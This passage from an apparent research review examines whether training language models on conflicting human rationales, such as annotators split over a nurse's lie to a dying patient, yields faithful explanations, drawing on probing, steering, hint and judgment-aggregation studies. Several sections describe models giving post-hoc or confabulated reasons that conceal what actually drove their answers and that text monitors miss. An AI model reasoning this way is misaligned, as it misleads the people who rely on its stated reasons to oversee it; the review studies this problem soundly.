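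Supplying a label doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, either. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) gives an example from *e-SNLI* in which a model wrote the same explanation whether it was given the label "neutral" or "contradiction". The explanation described a contradiction, so it contradicted the label "neutral". The training data had one label per item here too.

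### Testing for a link inside the model

A model can produce a verdict and a rationale in the same output through largely separate processes. Wiegreffe and colleagues pointed out that a large network might learn to predict labels and imitate human rationales equally well without sharing information between the two tasks. Their study is the founding work on testing whether the two are linked.

They compared a self-rationalizing model (the joint model below) with a pipeline of two networks, the second of which sees only the rationale. On the nurse case, a pipeline trained on the annotators' original pairs would rarely produce a mismatch, because its second network would label "It comforts him and harms nobody" as "acceptable". But its first network would have to generate one side's reasons before there was any verdict to explain.

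Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a model to predict labels from human rationales alone and tested how often it was correct. They used e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, one with three answer choices per question and one with five.

| What the predictor saw | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Joint model's rationale | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
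| Pipeline's rationale | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
| Human rationale and the input (separately trained predictor) | 98.72% | 90.42% | 80.84% |

A rationale could fail this test without contradicting the model's answer, so the 53.15% figure does not imply a mismatch rate of nearly half. The predictor had to recover the *correct* label, so a wrong answer with a coherent reason for it would count as a failure. Many rationales also make sense only alongside the question. With five choices, showing the predictor the question raised its accuracy on human rationales by 12 points. The e-SNLI rationales depend less on the input because the annotators were told to make them self-contained.

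The joint model's rationales pointed to the correct label more often than the pipeline's, and the joint model also did better on the tasks. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore used two tests to check whether its labels and rationales were connected internally.

The first, *robustness equivalence*, adds random noise to the numerical representation of the input. If the label and the rationale depend on the same processing, both should fail at similar noise levels. On CoS-E with three choices, both held up until the noise variance reached about 15 and failed by 20. One question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. At a variance of 15, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason, but at 20 it only repeated fragments of the question and wrote that "a hamburger is a hamburger".

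That result is weaker than it looks because both outputs depend on the same encoded input. Enough noise would probably ruin both at once, even if the model used the input in unrelated ways to produce them.

The second test, *feature importance agreement*, is more informative. It asks whether the words that matter for the label also matter for the rationale:

1. For each word or word piece in the input, the researchers calculated how strongly a tiny change in its representation would affect the label.
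2. They masked the most influential 10%, 20% or 30% and retrained the model on the masked data.
3. They compared the damage to the rationales with the damage from masking the same amount at random, then repeated the test in the other direction.

On all three datasets, masking the words that mattered for the label harmed the rationale more than masking random words did, and vice versa. The label and the rationale were therefore associated, though masking the words that mattered for the rationale hurt the labels less than masking the words that mattered for the labels.

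A faithful rationale needs this kind of association. If concern for trust produced the verdict and the rationale reports that concern, both must depend on whatever in the case raises it. But a closely associated rationale can still be unfaithful, because a model could choose "wrong" because of a stock phrase and then write a rationale to fit both the phrase and the verdict. Even "Wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody" could pass both tests, since the verdict and rationale might depend on the same words about a dying man and his son. The tests detect shared dependence on the input, regardless of what the rationale means. They also used data with a single correct label per item, so they can't show whether conflicting verdicts would weaken the association.

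### Contradictions between outputs

A model can also contradict itself from one input to the next. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, searched for such contradictions in the e-SNLI pipeline, which predicts the label from its explanation alone. They kept the first sentence of each item, the premise, and looked for a new second sentence, the hypothesis, that would make the model contradict its earlier explanation. The search had four steps:

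1. Train a reverse model that takes a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis to go with them.
2. Turn the original explanation into contradictory versions, by removing "not" or by moving its content into a template for another label.
3. Give each version to the reverse model and collect the hypotheses it writes.
4. Run the original model on these hypotheses and check whether it produces one of the contradictory explanations word for word.

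For a premise about a man snowboarding, the model first generated the explanation that "Snowboarding is done outside", so the man was outside in the snow. When the hypothesis was simply "The guy is outside", it labelled the pair a contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside".

The second explanation is false, but it supports its label. Explanations in this design usually do, since the network that turned them into labels was 96.83% accurate. The search mostly found contradictions between outputs that were each coherent on their own.

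Camburu and colleagues started from 9,824 test items and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. They read 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the 540 pairs are realistic, which is 4.51% of the number of test items. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had failed, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower, but the search missed any contradiction that the model worded differently.

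A later search found far more. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, added negations as well as removing them, and used a database of everyday knowledge to swap words for their opposites. On the same T5-based model, the older search succeeded for 2.19% of e-SNLI items and took ten days, while theirs succeeded for 12.88% and took 40 minutes. The results for all the models were:

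| Model and dataset | Items with a contradiction | Quality of explanations, rated by people (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 3.13% | 0.80 |
| WT5-base, e-SNLI | 12.88% | 0.76 |
| CAGE, CoS-E | 0.42% | 0.43 |
| WT5-base, CoS-E | 0.95% | 0.55 |

On CoS-E, WT5-base gave better explanations than CAGE but contradicted itself more often, although its figure comes from only 13 contradictions. On e-SNLI, the model with better explanations was also more consistent. Adding related facts to the input reduced the contradiction rate for every model, but WT5-base still contradicted itself on 11.45% of e-SNLI items.

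Neither search involved training on conflicting verdicts, because both datasets have one accepted answer per item. Even a model that learned the nurse case perfectly would contradict itself across outputs, because it would sometimes imitate B and sometimes D. Two random outputs would have opposite verdicts 48% of the time, although each would be one annotator's coherent view.

Greedy decoding wouldn't prevent this. It gives the same answer to the same input, but a search can reword the question until another annotator's reason becomes the most likely one. The more evenly annotators split, the less rewording the search would need. Such a search would therefore probably succeed more often on contested cases, and the extra successes wouldn't be evidence of mismatches within outputs. Among the five annotators themselves, six of the ten possible pairs disagree about the verdict.

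The contradictions that Jang and colleagues found are easier to call errors. WT5-base generated one explanation in which a dirt bike is a motorbike and another in which it isn't, and at most one of these can be right. For moral cases, searching for contradictions would be more useful on a model conditioned on a single annotator, whose answers should mostly agree with each other.

### Does copying reasons connect them to answers?

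*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) tested whether training a model on human rationales makes it decide for those reasons, using natural language inference and everyday questions. In the inference data, the word "sleeping" often accompanies the label "contradiction", so a model can score well by relying on that word. Training on rationales sometimes reduced this kind of reliance when there were few training examples, but tended to increase it when there were many. The models wrote the label before the rationale, and each item had one accepted label.

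Results are also mixed for models that write the rationale first. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, finetuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without rationales from GPT-3.5. Adding rationales improved accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on each of the four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18. Harder tasks generally benefited more.

The study also measured *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers sampled ten answers per question and measured confidence as the share that matched the most common answer. Finetuning usually damages calibration, and rationales reduced the damage on 12 tasks. That makes the confidence scores more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the answers followed from the rationales, because a model could ignore its rationale and still be well calibrated.

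This training data had no real conflict either, because Zhu and colleagues discarded every GPT-3.5 rationale that didn't lead to the correct answer. On contested moral cases, their confidence measure would also reflect human disagreement rather than doubt about a correct answer. A model that reproduced the five annotators' split on the nurse case, for example, would have a confidence of about 0.6.

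The most direct evidence that training a model to copy reasoning may loosen the connection between its reasoning and its answer comes from search tasks. *EKLAV* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained student models to rank passages or tables by relevance to a query, using data that included long reasoning traces from a larger model. Ordinary training had the student reproduce both the trace and the answer. In the EKLAV version, the student saw the trace during training, but the loss counted only the answer. After training, both students had to write their own reasoning.

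For table ranking, the researchers recorded which tables a trace mentioned and how recently it had mentioned each one. They then calculated how much this revealed about the model's top choice:

$$\frac{I(F;\hat{Y})}{H(\hat{Y})},$$

where $F$ stands for the recorded features, $\hat{Y}$ is the top choice, $I$ is the information they share and $H$ is the uncertainty about the choice without the trace. A value of 0 means that the features reveal nothing about the choice, and 1 means that they determine it.

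| Qwen3-8B model | Association between trace and choice |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0.373 |
| Trained on answers, without traces | 0.317 |
| EKLAV | 0.264 |
| Trained to copy traces and answers | 0.144 |

The model trained to write reasoning had the weakest association. This fits the earlier argument that the link between verdict and rationale accounts for a tiny part of the loss, and that most of the training goes into wording. But the measure is crude, because models that copy traces write longer ones, and it's hard to infer the choice from a trace that mentions every table, even if the choice follows from it. Singh and colleagues caution that the association doesn't establish what caused the answers.

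They also counted reversals of a stated judgment in 899 matched pairs of traces from the passage task. The copying student reversed its judgment in 16.0% of traces, compared with 5.2% for the EKLAV student. However, the copying student also stated its judgment more often, an average of 2.3 times per trace against 1.4. That gave it roughly 1.3 opportunities per trace to reverse its judgment, compared with about 0.4 or 0.5 for the EKLAV student. The reversal rates per opportunity are similar, at around 12% for the copying student and 10% to 15% for the EKLAV student. Most of the difference may therefore come from how often each student restates its judgment.

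A reversal within a trace isn't necessarily a mismatch, since a good argument can start with one judgment and end with another. The training data also didn't contain disputes between people, because each query had a single target answer. Human rationales are usually much shorter than these traces, so the verdict makes up a larger share of what the model learns to write, and training on them may weaken the connection between rationale and verdict less.

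## Does the training teach post-hoc rationalization?

There is a simple argument that the training teaches post-hoc rationalization. In the nurse case, annotators A, B and C give good rationales for "wrong", and D and E give a good one for "acceptable". A model trained on all five learns to write a fitting rationale after either verdict. If it can justify either one, the rationale doesn't seem to constrain the verdict.

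The argument is right about the ability, but it says little about how the model reaches its verdicts. The probability of a verdict $v$ with a rationale $r$ factors in two ways:

$$P(v, r \mid x) = P(v \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, v) = P(r \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, r).$$

In the first version, the verdict depends only on the case, and the rationale has to fit the verdict. In the second, the rationale comes first and the verdict has to fit it. Each rationale in the nurse case goes with only one verdict, so the rationale determines the verdict ($P(v \mid x, r)$ is always 0 or 1). The five training examples are compatible with both versions.

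Conflict can even give the rationale more to do, because when annotators split, a rationale-first model's choice of rationale can decide the verdict.

### What the order of writing settles

When a model writes its verdict before its rationale, the rationale is post hoc because it comes too late to affect the verdict. With random sampling, the verdict also depends partly on chance. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6, which verdict it writes depends on a random draw. The rationale "It breaks the trust that nurses depend on" may explain why "wrong" was likely, but it can't explain why the model wrote "wrong" this time and "acceptable" the next.

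The rationale can still describe real grounds for the verdict. Suppose something inside the model that tracks trust in nurses raised the probability of "wrong" from 0.3 to 0.6, and the same processing then led to B's sentence. That sentence would describe a consideration that affected the verdict, even though the model wrote it afterward.

Rationale-first output has the opposite weakness, because the verdict may be fixed before the model writes any reasons. But the model's internal state before the first word depends only on the input, so it's the same on every run. If the model outputs "wrong" on 60% of runs and "acceptable" on 40% for the same input, the verdict can't have been fixed at that point.

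The model could still settle on a verdict almost as soon as it starts the rationale. In the nurse case, the second word, "breaks" or "comforts", already determines the verdict, and the rest of the rationale might only defend it.

### The forced-verdict test

One way to study this is to impose each verdict in turn and compare the rationales:

1. Run the model on the case many times and record how often it gives each verdict.
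2. Start its answer with "Wrong" and let it continue, then do the same with "Acceptable".
3. Ask people who don't know the model's usual verdict to rate how well each rationale supports the verdict before it, and to mark any facts that the case doesn't contain.
4. Check whether the rationales get worse when the model would rarely have chosen that verdict unprompted.

Zhao and Daumé's consistency score could supplement the ratings, because it compares how likely a rationale is after each verdict.

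When a model gives its verdict first, the rationale doesn't depend on who chose the verdict. The model computes each word from the text so far, and that text is the same whether the model sampled "Wrong" or a researcher typed it. If the model outputs "acceptable" 1% of the time, the forced rationales for "acceptable" are the ones it would generate in that 1%, and the test collects them with far fewer samples.

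A rationale-first model writes its reasons before its verdict, so researchers who want the verdict to come first would have to put it in the prompt. That changes the input, and the model may treat the verdict as a sign of what the user wants to hear.

If the model writes equally fluent rationales for both verdicts, a good rationale is poor evidence of why it gave the verdict it did, since it could have written an equally good one for the opposite verdict. Reasons may still have played a part, just as a judge who could write a persuasive opinion for either party may still decide on the merits. Even an ideal learner would write equally fluent rationales for both verdicts on the nurse case, and each would be some annotator's own view. Unequal fluency wouldn't prove that the rationales are faithful, because the model may just have seen fewer examples on one side.

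Uncontested cases are more revealing. Suppose the nurse pockets the patient's watch and all five annotators say "wrong". None of them offers a reason for "acceptable", so a model forced to start with that verdict has no annotator's reason to support it. It might invent a fact, such as that the patient had promised her the watch. It might also produce a mismatch between verdict and reason, such as "Acceptable. She robbed a dying man."

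If a model trained on conflicting rationales defended the theft more smoothly than one trained on agreeing rationales, the conflict would have taught it a general skill at justifying actions. That wouldn't show that the model uses the skill on its own, since both models might condemn the theft nearly every time when not asked to defend it.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Experiments on models' internal states can test more directly whether a verdict precedes its reasons. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four yes-or-no tasks. One is a moral task, Social Chemistry, in which the model judges whether an action such as "telling on people" is appropriate. The researchers put four worked examples in the prompt, without finetuning the models, and had each model reason before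 answering.

They then built a probe, a simple predictor that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They took the activations at the last token before the reasoning and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

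For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point along $w$. The researchers report its performance as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

For 50 correct answers per model and task, they also replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version altered to imply the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

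| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Plausibility of sports claims | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On Social Chemistry, the moral task, probes could predict the model's answer almost perfectly before it had written any reasons, and removing the reasons changed at most one answer in 50. Misleading reasons did change some answers, so the early answer was not always final. The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning raised the model's accuracy by an average of about 10 percentage points. Reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy on Social Chemistry.

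The Social Chemistry items are only a few words long, such as "Keeping things clean", so there is little to reason about and an early answer isn't surprising. The probe may also be detecting a consideration rather than a verdict. Cox and colleagues looked up the words that the probe's direction promoted most in the smallest Gemma model. The list for "appropriate" included "benefit" and the list for the opposite included "warning" and "nightmare", among many meaningless fragments. If a representation of harm produces the verdict and the rationale then mentions harm, the rationale is fairly faithful even though it comes after the verdict.

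Contested cases would make a better test. If annotators split 60 to 40 on every case, with the majority choosing "wrong" in half the cases and "acceptable" in the other half, and a rationale-first model reproduced those splits, a probe applied before the rationale could reach an AUC of at most 0.6. A much higher score would mean that the model had settled on one verdict per case, even if its rationales varied.

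### Steering the answer and watching the reasons

Cox and colleagues next checked whether the direction influences the answer or only predicts it. On questions the model had got right, they added a multiple of $w$ to its activations at every token as it wrote, to push it towards the wrong answer. For comparison, on other questions they pushed the activations by the same amount in a random direction at right angles to $w$. Pushing along $w$ changed more answers than pushing in a random direction for every model and task, and the gap was clearest in the two largest models.

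The push also acts on the tokens where the model writes its final answer, so part of this effect may come from biasing that choice directly rather than from changing an early decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether they changed an answer the model had already committed to.

The reasoning for the changed answers failed in three ways. Some outputs stated something false that supported the new answer, which the researchers call *confabulation*. Others stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow, which they call *non-entailment*. The rest stated something false and also drew a conclusion that didn't follow, which they call *hallucination*.

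In a random sample of 200 outputs, GPT-5-mini found 47 confabulations, 40 cases of non-entailment and 108 hallucinations. It labeled the other five sound, although all the answers were wrong. When it judged the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Hallucination became more common as the push got stronger, so some of it probably comes from damage to the model rather than an effort to defend an answer.

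In the logic task, a steered model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. This is the same fault as "Wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody", and a check for mismatches between rationale and conclusion could catch it. Confabulation is harder to catch because the conclusion follows from the rationale. One model, steered towards approving of "telling on people", wrote that this is also known as whistleblowing and is generally commendable. GPT-5-mini marked the claim about whistleblowing as false, but a person could reasonably dispute that. With moral rationales, it's often unclear whether a premise is a fabrication or an unusual way of describing the case.

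These failures show what can happen when something pushes a model away from its own answer, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. The result also may not carry over to models trained at length to reason before answering. In gpt-oss-20b, one such model, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering worked hardly any better than a random push.

### When a hint supplies the verdict

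A hint in the prompt can also fix an answer in advance. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science, algebra and everyday life, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, a "correct choice" tag in the text, or an answer placed in the conversation as if the model had already given it.

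The last kind of hint resembles the forced-verdict test. The model is shown an answer attributed to it and has to explain its reasoning before answering again. Of the three hints, this one most often made a model switch to the suggested answer. The researchers didn't compare how well the models argued for different imposed answers, so their experiment covers only part of the forced-verdict test.

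They called an output *motivated* if the model gave the hinted answer but had answered differently without the hint. It was *aligned* if the model gave the hinted answer both times, and *resistant* if it kept its own answer despite the hint. For the expert and tag hints, they dropped outputs whose reasoning mentioned the hint. The remaining motivated and aligned outputs are hard to tell apart by reading them, since both argue for the hinted answer.

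A probe applied before the model began reasoning distinguished motivated outputs from the other two kinds with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared probes with GPT-5-nano on the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned outputs. GPT-5-nano read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer, but the probe applied before reasoning did about as well. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

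The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which were trained on many labelled examples for each model, dataset and type of hint, while GPT-5-nano received only instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labels, or a larger monitor, might have closed some of the gap. The result is still a useful warning that a convincing rationale can leave out information about its origin that the model's activations contain.

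Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had suggested. In Qwen, on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, accuracy at the best layer was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. The model may have returned to the hint as it approached its answer. But for Qwen and Gemma, the probes also recovered the hint easily when the output didn't follow it, so the hint's presence in the activations doesn't mean that it caused the answer.

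None of these tasks was moral, and the method would need to change to work on a model that reproduces human disagreement. Suppose such a model says the nurse acted wrongly in 60% of runs and acceptably in 40%, and ignores a hint that she acted acceptably. With random sampling, it would still say "wrong" without the hint and "acceptable" with it in 24% of paired runs ($0.6 \times 0.4$), and the method would count each of those pairs as motivated. Mirtaheri and Belkin avoided these chance changes by using greedy decoding. For contested cases, researchers could compare how often the model gives each verdict over many runs with and without the hint.

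### Moral reasons before and after the decision

The largest comparison of the two orders on moral dilemmas examined only the models' outputs. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave 85 models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The models included versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen. They reasoned and then decided in one condition, and decided and then explained in the other.

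Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight are consequentialist and appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, while the other eight are deontological and appeal to duties, rights or fairness, such as treating everyone as equal. Gemini's labels had an F1 score of 0.82 on a sample that two graduate students had labelled by hand. The researchers then subtracted the deontological share of reasons from the consequentialist share, which gives a score from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist).

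| Dilemmas that vary | Reasons before the decision | Reasons after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| All | 0.052 | 0.230 |

Samway and colleagues describe reasoning before the decision as tending towards deontology. The averages fit a weaker claim, that this reasoning was close to balanced between deontology and consequentialism, and that explanations after the decision were more consequentialist. The overall difference of 0.178 is statistically significant (p < 0.001) and is equivalent to moving about nine reasons in a hundred from deontological to consequentialist.

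The order of reasoning and deciding also affected the decisions. When the groups differed in size, the average score for how often models saved the larger one was 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first. Samway and colleagues suggest that models which decide first rely more on associations with particular kinds of people, then justify the result on consequentialist grounds. For example, a model that saves one doctor over five criminals might cite the doctor's future contribution.

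Post-hoc rationalization is a plausible explanation, but the data also fit a more innocent one. If reasoning first and deciding first lead to different decisions, those decisions may well involve different considerations, and each set of reasons could accurately explain its own decision. The prompts also differed. Models kept reasoning first when the prompt called the reasoning section a "scratchpad", so the researchers renamed it "reasoning" for the decide-first condition.

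The reasons also vary with the kind of model. Samway and colleagues paired six models trained to reason at length with similar ordinary models. Both kinds reasoned before deciding, but the reasoning models were more consequentialist in five of the six pairs. The average difference across all six was 0.16, almost as large as the effect of order.

Their strongest evidence for rationalization is that reasons written before a decision generally predicted how often a model saved the larger group better than reasons written afterward did. These correlations compare whole models, so they don't show that a given reason produced a given decision.

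### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Training can also make explanations more faithful, even when the explanations in the training data are out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how their answer would change if part of the input were removed. One task used stories from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum behind the Moral Dilemma Dataset, and removed an instruction about how to judge them. The other tasks concerned hints in multiple-choice questions and refusals of user requests.

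The researchers recorded how Qwen3-8B behaved with and without the removable part, and used this to write true explanations, such as that the answer would change from A to B. They then finetuned the model on those explanations while holding its other behaviour close to the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big].$$

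Here $e$ is the explanation, $q$ is the question about the missing part, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_M$ is the model being trained. The second term penalises changes in the answers $y$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The model's behaviour drifted a little anyway, so some of the training explanations became false. On new examples where its old and current behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations tended to match its current behaviour, which Guo and colleagues call *introspective coupling*. Among explanations that matched one or the other, 82% matched the current behaviour for the forum stories, 79% for the hints and 63% for the refusals.

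They also found signs of it inside the model. In the hint task, they copied activations from one input to another and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the trained model, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty on changed answers and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the trained model used much of the same processing to answer and to explain.

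Coupling disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty and let the behaviour drift further. Their main hypothesis is that coupling requires the training explanations to stay close to the model's current behaviour. To test this, they rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share was true of the model at that moment. Coupling appeared when the share was at least 0.7 and collapsed at 0.6 or below.

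That threshold doesn't apply to every training setup. The test used a higher learning rate (larger steps in each update) than the main experiments, because at the usual rate even many false explanations did little harm. Coupling also survived when all the training explanations described Llama-3.1-8B, whose explanations matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples. However, accuracy about the model's own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%. Other results count against the hypothesis, because a higher learning rate widened the advantage for current behaviour even as the model drifted further from its original state.

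Guo and colleagues didn't train on human rationales, so what follows is inference. The five rationales in the nurse case can be put in the same form by asking what verdict each annotator would give if an old friend of the patient had told the lie. A and C imply that the verdict would stay "wrong", B that it would change to "acceptable", and D and E that it would stay "acceptable". A model with one fixed verdict for each version can match at most two of the five rationales, an agreement of 0.4. If the model has already written "wrong" on the original case, only A, B and C are relevant, and it can match at most two of those three.

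Conflict therefore reduces the agreement that coupling seems to need. A more basic problem is that even if the annotators all agreed, their rationales would describe their own reasons, not the model's. If the words "though he has not" produce the model's verdict, five identical rationales about trust would all explain that verdict falsely. Ordinary rationale finetuning also has no term that rewards a rationale for being true of the model, and it usually lacks the penalty that kept behaviour steady in these experiments.

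Changing the verdicts need not prevent coupling by itself. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions without explanations for them, alongside the usual explanation training on hints. The model then explained its new behaviour correctly 90.5% of the time. But the explanations it had trained on were accurate reports of a model's behaviour, in a fixed format. Before training on human rationales, a developer could estimate how well they agree with the model's behaviour by varying each case, recording how the model's verdict changes, and comparing that with what each annotator's reason implies.

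## Does the training produce arguments that no annotator would endorse?

A rationale can support its verdict, and even accurately describe what produced that verdict, and still be an argument that every annotator rejects. Legal scholars found a similar problem in courts with several judges. The court must give reasons for its ruling, and the ruling can depend on whether the judges vote on those reasons or on the ruling itself. This problem is called the *doctrinal paradox*. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) credits Kornhauser and Sager's papers on it with starting the field of judgment aggregation, which studies how to combine people's yes-or-no answers to connected questions.

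### When majorities contradict each other

In a common version of the paradox, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it (Grandi, 2018, *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*).

| | Valid contract | Contract broken | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

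Each judge is consistent, but the majority votes contradict each other. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the reasons but not if they vote on the ruling.

A cleverer voting rule can't fully solve this. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet all of the following conditions, which *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) sets out:

- The rule works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments.
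- Its results are complete and consistent too, so it accepts either each proposition or its negation and never contradicts itself.
- It counts everyone's judgments equally (*anonymity*).
- It applies the same standard to every proposition, so it accepts both or neither of two propositions with the same supporters (*systematicity*).

The theorem also requires logically connected propositions. According to *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017), two propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negations of all three are enough.

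The court case shows why the conditions clash. If people and propositions all count equally, only the number of supporters matters. "Valid contract", "contract broken" and "not liable" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is accepting none, because the rule would then have to accept their negations, namely that there was no valid contract, that nobody broke it, and that the defendant is liable.

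Any rule that people use must therefore lack some desirable property. Majority voting on every proposition does not guarantee consistency. A *premise-based* procedure takes votes only on the reasons and derives the verdict from the results. It stays consistent, but it treats reasons and verdicts differently and can overrule the verdict that most people gave.

Majority voting keeps rationales with a single reason consistent. If everyone agrees that breaking trust is wrong, and most people think the nurse broke trust, then most people also think she acted wrongly. Grandi proves that majority voting gives consistent results whenever the logical links between propositions can be broken down into links between at most two propositions. This doesn't cover an argument that needs two premises together, because it links three propositions, the two premises and the conclusion.

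### Three premises and no supporters

In the court case, Judge 1 accepts the whole argument for liability, but with three premises it's possible that nobody does. Suppose three new annotators, F, G and H, judge the nurse case. They all agree that lying to a patient is wrong exactly when he believes the lie, would have wanted the truth and could have borne it.

| Annotator | He believed her | He would have wanted the truth | He could have borne it | Verdict |
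|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | no | yes | yes | acceptable |
| G | yes | no | yes | acceptable |
| H | yes | yes | no | acceptable |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | acceptable |

An argument from the majority's premises would be:

> Wrong. He believed her, but he would have wanted the truth and could have borne it.

Two of the three annotators accept each claim, and all three accept the principle that leads from the claims to the verdict. Yet all three say the nurse acted acceptably.

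This argument passes any check that the verdict follows from the rationale. A predictor given only the rationale would probably answer "wrong", as would a judge model continuing the reasoning. A logic solver given the shared principle could prove the verdict.

Requiring more than a simple majority for each premise helps, but it doesn't rule out arguments that no annotator would endorse. If an argument has $k$ premises and each of $k$ annotators rejects a different one, every premise has the support of $(k-1)/k$ of the annotators, but no annotator accepts all of them. With ten premises, each has 90% support.

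Endriss and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which any one of three grounds is enough for a conclusion and each of three people accepts a different ground. All three accept the conclusion, but they reject each ground by two to one, so deciding by majority vote on the grounds means rejecting the conclusion. Similarly, in the original nurse case, suppose that A, B and C each accept only their own objection, D and E accept none, and nothing else could make the lie wrong. The five annotators then reject every objection by four to one, which implies that the lie is "acceptable", although three of them say it is "wrong".

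Conflicts of this kind may be common in large groups. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of accepting each of three premises, independently. In a large group, a majority will almost certainly accept each premise, but only about 34% of people ($0.7^3$) will accept all three, so most will say "acceptable". *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) cites a result by List that the probability of the paradox approaches 1 under some assumptions about people's opinions and 0 under others.

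Arguments that nobody accepts are much rarer. With 32 annotators, the average in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, about 11 would accept the three-premise argument. The risk grows with the number of premises. With ten such premises, fewer than 3% of people would accept them all, and there would be a 40% chance that none of the 32 annotators did. Real opinions tend to be correlated, so the true risk is probably lower.

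### Why a model is not a voting rule

A language model samples text instead of counting votes. If it perfectly fitted the mixture of arguments written by F, G and H, it could never produce the argument above, because none of the three would write all of it.

A model that fits the mixture badly can come much closer to voting. Suppose it has learned how often people accept each premise, but not which premises the same person accepts. With random sampling, it would assert all three in about 30% of outputs ($(2/3)^3$). With greedy decoding, it would choose the majority's answer on each premise, as a vote would, and so assert all three every time.

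This also assumes that annotators write down the premises they accept. F would more likely write "Acceptable. He saw through it" and leave out the two premises that favour the other verdict. The majorities would then exist in the annotators' opinions but not in the training text. With ordinary rationales, blended arguments are more likely to arise when a model starts with one annotator's reasoning and switches to another's.

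### A real explanation that contradicts itself

Sarumi and colleagues include an output that looks like such a blend. The source text describes research suggesting that investment in information technology explains most of the acceleration in labour productivity growth. In the statement to be labelled, the acceleration is attributed to investment in the financial sector instead. The model's explanation contains the conclusion, drawn from the text, that the financial sector "is not involved in this explanation", followed immediately by the claim that we don't know whether investment in the financial sector is involved.

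These sentences contradict each other, but the model was imitating only one annotator, whose own explanation has two parts on separate lines. One is that information technology explains the acceleration and the financial sector doesn't. The other is that we don't know whether either kind of investment is a subsector of the other.

The data come from VariErr NLI, so this annotator almost certainly chose both "contradiction" and "neutral" and wrote one line in defence of each. The lines make sense as defences of two possible labels. The model joined them into one explanation and dropped the point about subsectors, which was the reason for the doubt.

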